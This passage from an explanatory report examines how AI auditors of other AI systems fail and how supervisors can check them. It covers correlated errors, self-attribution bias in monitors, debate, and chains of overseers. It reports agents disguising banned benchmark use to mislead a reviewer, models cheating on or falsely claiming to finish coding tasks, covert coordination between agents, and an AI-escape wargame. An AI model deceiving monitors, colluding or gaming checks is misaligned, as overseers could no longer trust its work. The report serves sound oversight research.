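The public has to judge investigators' published findings with even less evidence. The private report on the Hugging Face incident quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. To protect its intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only 30 in the public version, so Wijk and colleagues paraphrased some of the others. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, but the investigators could say whether it had removed anything important.

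METR asks for a similar right in the approach to risk assessment that it published on 14 October 2026. The company being assessed may redact non-public information, but METR may disclose whether the company did so and whether any of METR's findings depend significantly on the redacted information. Readers can then find out which conclusions they have to take on trust.

In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

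Earlier terms were more restrictive. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) explain in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic could have vetoed publication of their review. Anthropic neither vetoed nor redacted it. But a right of veto makes published reviews harder to interpret as a group, because the public may never hear about the ones a company blocks.

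The METR reviewers had worked only from Anthropic's own internal report. Under the arrangement described in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a METR team now has access similar to an employee's and will publish the results of its assessments. This access lets outsiders check far more of what a company claims, but it also gives them so much to read that they will probably need AI reviewers of their own.

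## When the auditor itself may be wrong or dishonest

When an outside team uses its own AI reviewers to check a company's audit, the value of this second opinion depends on whether both sets of reviewers make the same mistakes. An auditor may make an ordinary error, make the same mistake as its target, adopt the target's view of events or deliberately deceive its supervisor. The evidence for these problems varies widely, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

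### Four ways an auditor can fail

Ordinary errors are the best documented. In AuditBench, the default agent missed the planted behaviour in nearly two thirds of its runs. Judge models can also change their verdicts for no good reason. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that the small Qwen3-1.7B changed 32% of its verdicts when it saw the same two answers in the opposite order, and the much stronger MiniMax-M2.7 changed 14.7%. A supervisor can expose this kind of error by repeating the test, because the verdicts will differ.

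Repeating an audit doesn't expose an error that the auditor shares with its target. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they picked the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more of their errors in common, even when they came from different developers. When a model graded others' answers, it overrated models weaker than itself, because it marked as correct any wrong answer it would have given too.

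*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judge models give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble their own. Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was the more accurate of the two. The pattern held for all nine judges after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

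In the Hugging Face investigation, analysis agents tended to believe the agents they were reading about. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) studied a more extreme case of this bias, in which a model judges its own action. The study kept the action the same and changed only how the model encountered it. Claude Opus 4 sometimes gave a leak of confidential documents a risk score of 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but 0 when the leak was its own previous step. In another test, monitors were five times more likely to approve a code patch that had followed a malicious instruction. Simply telling a model that it had written something had little effect.

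A supervisor can avoid this version of the problem by sending each judgement to a fresh instance. But that may not be enough, because the analysis agents in the Hugging Face case were already separate from the agents they read about.

There is much less evidence of deliberate deception. In experiments by Chen and colleagues, an AI monitor caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts to develop a training method. In eight of the 39, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan, for example by disguising a banned use of benchmark data. None of the eight reached the top three on its leaderboard. These agents were trying to raise their scores and had no audit target to protect, and the count includes only the attempts the monitor recognised. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) also cites research in which agents coordinated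 covertly, so an auditor and its target could in principle mislead people together.

### An argument that does not need dishonest agents

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, argue that honest agents could still lead a developer to release a dangerous model. The four researchers work at the UK's AI Security Institute. Their argument concerns agents that do alignment research, which includes much of the work of an auditor, and it runs as follows:

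1. Before releasing a new model, the developer needs an estimate of the probability that it is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden goal. The estimate has to be accurate as well as reassuring.
2. Nobody can measure this directly, because that would mean giving a possibly dangerous model a chance to do serious harm. Researchers use substitutes, such as honesty tests and models with planted behaviours, and then judge what the results imply about the real model.
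3. These judgements have no clear marking scheme, and people get them wrong in systematic ways.
4. The research will therefore contain errors that reviewers miss, and errors made by agents will be harder to spot than errors made by people.
5. In most sciences, later experiments or practical failures reveal such errors. Here, the developer might discover the error only after releasing the model.

The developer could therefore be confident and wrong, even if no agent had tried to deceive anyone.

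The argument depends mostly on the fourth premise. One reason to accept it is that agents make unfamiliar kinds of mistakes. Bowkis and colleagues imagine an agent that saves a test for scheming as "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the target. A human researcher would be unlikely to do this, so a reviewer might not think to check for it. Models can also recognise an author from subtle features of a text, so an auditor's prompts might reveal a test in ways no reviewer would notice.

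People can understand a mistake like the file name once somebody points it out. But some arguments for the safety of a very advanced model might rely on concepts people don't have, or on patterns an agent has learned from more data than anyone could read. A reviewer couldn't follow such an argument well enough to find an error in it. This is the most speculative part of the case, since today's auditors mostly report behaviours with ordinary names, such as flattery or sabotage.

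The argument does not require scheming, because agents learn from human approval, and training on that approval removes the errors that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose an agent makes 100 errors, reviewers catch 80, and further training removes nine tenths of the kinds of errors they caught. The agent now looks ten times more reliable because reviewers find eight errors instead of 80, but it still makes the 20 errors they never noticed.

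Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' tests on impossible coding tasks as evidence that agents already favour appearing to succeed. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. The developers caught all of these cases, so the tests show that agents will produce misleading work but can't show how much of it gets past reviewers.

The final assessment can also be wrong even when every individual study is sound. Suppose the chance that a model is scheming is 20%, and ten studies each halve the odds. If the studies are independent, the chance falls to about 0.02%. But if they all rely on the same theory of how models behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong and the studies are worthless, the chance of scheming cannot be lower than 2%, however many similar studies the agents add.

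### Tasks with a measure chosen in advance

Chen and colleagues reply that some alignment research is "comparatively safe" to automate. They accept the concern about tasks that people judge badly, but argue that when agents try to fix a known failure, such as sycophancy, the fix is scored on benchmarks chosen in advance, so a persuasive write-up cannot raise the score.

The reply is convincing for that kind of task, and the fixes carried over to benchmarks the agents had never seen. But somebody has to choose the benchmarks well, because the improvement did not generalise when the agents optimised for only one. Chen and colleagues also say that their tests are only proxies for how a model would misbehave in actual use.

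The reply is weaker for auditing, because an audit is often what measures the result. In one experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, and Petri's audits determined which data worked best. The resulting model scored 65% for alignment, compared with 72% for the released model. Both scores would miss any behaviour that Petri fails to bring out.

| Part of an audit | Measure available in advance |
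|---|---|
| Finding a planted behaviour | The answer key |
| Testing whether an edit to a prompt changes a behaviour | The change in how often it occurs |
| Estimating how common a named behaviour is | A count, once people agree what to include |
| Choosing which behaviours to look for | None |
| Deciding whether a test resembles real use | None |
| Concluding that the model is safe enough to release | None |

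An auditor working on tasks in the upper half of the table also has to make decisions that belong in the lower half. Bowkis and colleagues point out that an agent testing a model has to decide how to build each situation and how to interpret the model's behavior. The reply therefore gives a supervisor good reason to trust an agent's measurements, but much less reason to trust its interpretation of them.

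### Why a second auditor adds less than it seems

If one auditor misses 20% of problems, a second seems likely to catch most of them. Let p_A and p_B be the shares of problems that auditors A and B miss, and let ρ be the correlation between their misses. The share that both miss is

p_A p_B + ρ√(p_A(1 − p_A) p_B(1 − p_B)).

Suppose two auditors each miss 20% of problems, and ρ is the correlation between their misses. If the auditors are independent, ρ is 0 and both miss the same problem 0.2 × 0.2, or 4%, of the time. If ρ is 0.5, this rises to 0.04 + 0.5 × 0.16, or 12%. Out of 1,000 problems, the first auditor misses 200. An independent second auditor would catch 160 of those, while one with ρ = 0.5 would catch 80.

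Adding more auditors may hardly help. Ghanem and Al-Bander borrow a model from reliability engineering in which some misses have a common cause, such as a flaw in a language model that all the auditors share. Let γ be the share of problems that every auditor misses for this reason, and q the chance that an auditor misses any other problem. With k auditors, the share of problems that escape is

γ + (1 − γ)qᵏ.

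A miss rate of 20% and a correlation of 0.5 correspond to γ = 11.1% and q = 10%.

| Number of auditors | Missed by all, if independent | Missed by all, with a common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 12% |
| 3 | 0.8% | 11.2% |
| 5 | 0.03% | 11.1% |

The second auditor is still worth having because it reduces misses from 20% to 12%. After that, an organisation would do better to look for a different kind of auditor than to add another of the same kind.

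### Auditors from different developers

Using models from several developers probably reduces the correlation. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 within panels of a single Qwen3 model, and 0.66 to 0.71 for MiniMax panels. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports an average of 0.39 among nine models from seven families. The tasks differed, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

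A correlation of 0.39 is still high enough to waste most of the panel. The number of independent votes that n correlated judges are worth is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ),

which comes to about 2.2 for Kohli's nine judges. They had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the majority view of 100 people served as the right answer. The panel scored 72.0%, and its best member alone scored 71.8%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case. Even when they agreed unanimously, they were right only 90.9% of the time.

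Some of these items were hard, and people disagreed about them too. But Kohli estimates that difficulty explains at most about a third of the panel's shortfall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports higher correlations, of 0.74 to 0.82, between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini. That result is harder to interpret, because a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction, and some of the answers may have been in the models' training data.

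None of these studies tested auditors that choose their own experiments. Two agents could share many false beliefs and still find different problems because they looked in different places. Agents from different developers could also miss the same problems because they used the same seed instructions.

An auditor from a different developer can still lack independence in other ways. Ghanem and Al-Bander would grade every audit from 0 to 3, separately, on who controls the auditor, which components it shares with the target, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The lowest grade becomes the grade for the whole audit. By this standard, an auditor from a rival company would add little if it read only logs that the audited company could have edited.

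### Testing the auditor with known answers

Planted faults can also show how much two auditors' misses overlap. If both auditors examine the same 100 targets with planted faults, each misses 20, and 12 of those misses are shared, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. To measure false alarms, supervisors need many more harmless targets (benign controls) than the two in the saboteur test. An auditor would have to clear about 60 without a mistake before supervisors could be confident that its false-positive rate was below 5%.

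The planted faults in these tests may not resemble natural ones, and the tests can also miss a monitor's leniency towards its own actions. Khullar and colleagues found that models were most lenient towards actions they had just taken. In a new conversation, a model rating its own code patches scored a working patch above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 89% when it wrote and rated a patch in the same response. The effect was much weaker for actions that another model or a person had written. A developer that tests its monitor on a fixed set of examples will therefore tend to overestimate how well the monitor works in practice.

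Supervisors should test the auditor in the set-up it will use in a real audit. They should also conceal which cases are tests, although a deceptive auditor might still recognise them and behave well. Bowkis and colleagues propose a test of the whole review process, in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and another team uses agents to help find them. Because an agent chooses the errors, some may be ones that people would not have thought to plant. However, the test can't include errors that neither the agent nor its team knows how to make.

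### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the argument about automated alignment, and two colleagues proposed a method called debate in 2018. Two equally capable AI systems defend opposing answers, and a person or a weaker model decides which is right. A judge who can't find the flaw in an argument alone may still recognise it when an opponent points it out.

In an ordinary audit, one auditor presents one conclusion and no opponent argues against it. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes a 2024 experiment on this arrangement, in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was right half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result.

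*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) compared debate with a single adviser, using 507 human judgements across five experiments. In the debates, Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides of questions on little-known scientific and technological developments. The judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after they read a debate. With a single adviser, it showed no clear change, going from 51.3% to 48.8%.

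The improvement is encouraging, but with about 100 people in each experiment, the final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve. Groups did better when their members voted after a debate and the researchers weighted the votes. Their accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In an earlier experiment on claims about COVID-19, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found a gain of 6.9% from debate and none from a single adviser.

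Debate has had mixed results with AI judges. In one test by Carro and colleagues, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that could be due to chance. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reports a benefit in a different task, where the judge sees a proposed answer and a critic's argument about it. An organisation should therefore test debate with its own judge model before relying on it.

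Debate would suit a specific dispute in an audit. If one agent argues that a transcript shows sabotage and another that it shows an honest repair, the supervisor learns which lines to read. But debate can't reveal a fault that neither agent has noticed, and two dishonest agents could agree to hide one. Bowkis and colleagues add that debate breaks a claim into a chain of logical steps, while a safety assessment has to combine many uncertain and related pieces of evidence. They know of no existing method that combines such evidence well.

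### Chains of overseers

If a person can't judge a very capable auditor, a somewhat weaker AI system might, and a person might be able to judge that one. Engels estimated how often such a chain would succeed by having language models play four games in which a guard tries to stop an opponent. The games provided ratings on the Elo scale used in chess. If the opponent's rating is higher by d points, the guard's chance of winning is

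1 / (1 + 10^(d/400)).

Every step of the chain has to succeed, so the overall success rate is the product of the steps' success rates. If each of five steps succeeds 90% of the time, the whole chain succeeds only 59% of the time.

The estimates below are for a final opponent 400 points above the first guard in general ability, with the best number of steps for each game.

| Game | The guard's task | Estimated success |
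|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the debater with the right answer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Identify a hidden enemy in a group | 13.5% |
| Backdoor code | Find a hidden function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a role-play | 9.4% |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other games partly because a judge could succeed 50% of the time by flipping a coin. The chain would fail nine times out of ten in the backdoor game, which is the closest of the games to an audit.

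The figures are better evidence that chains need testing than that they will fail at any particular rate. The opponents were models instructed to misbehave, and the estimates extend lines fitted to simple games. The calculation also treats the steps as independent, although one wrongly approved model could affect every later step.

### Where the checking can stop

Each of these remedies adds another system that somebody has to check. *Pramana* (2026) describes the problem for judge models. Researchers need the right answers to measure a judge's accuracy. Without those answers, they need a better judge, whose accuracy they also have to measure.

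The regress can end when a finding doesn't depend on trusting anyone. If an auditor reports that the shop's refund agent pays more after legal threats, the supervisor can repeat the comparison on a copy of the agent. If the supervisor runs the test and sees the target's real responses, it doesn't matter whether the auditor was biased or dishonest. Ghanem and Al-Bander similarly suggest that a person repeat the checks on which an audit's conclusion depends. A person shares none of the auditor's software, although some problems are hard for both people and machines.

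Authentic evidence can still be incomplete. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that recorded the contents of 3,413 web addresses and had to exclude 82 because it might have captured only part of each page. They therefore want every important record to include a description of what it covers and what it leaves out.

A report that the target has no hidden fault is much harder to settle, because there is nothing to reproduce. The supervisor can only work out how much the report should change their mind. Suppose 10% of similar models have a certain fault, and an auditor misses it 20% of the time but never raises a false alarm. After a clean report, the chance that the model has the fault is

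0.1 × 0.2 / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

A second clean report lowers this to 0.4% if the auditors' misses are independent, but only to 1.3% if the correlation is 0.5.

The calculation depends on the 20% miss rate, which has to come from tests with planted faults. But if the auditor misses 60% of natural faults, a single clean report leaves a 6.3% chance that the fault is there. Another auditor could assess how closely the planted faults resemble natural ones, but the supervisor would then need a reason to believe that auditor. For now, a person has to make this judgement, and Bowkis and colleagues expect people to get judgements of this kind wrong.
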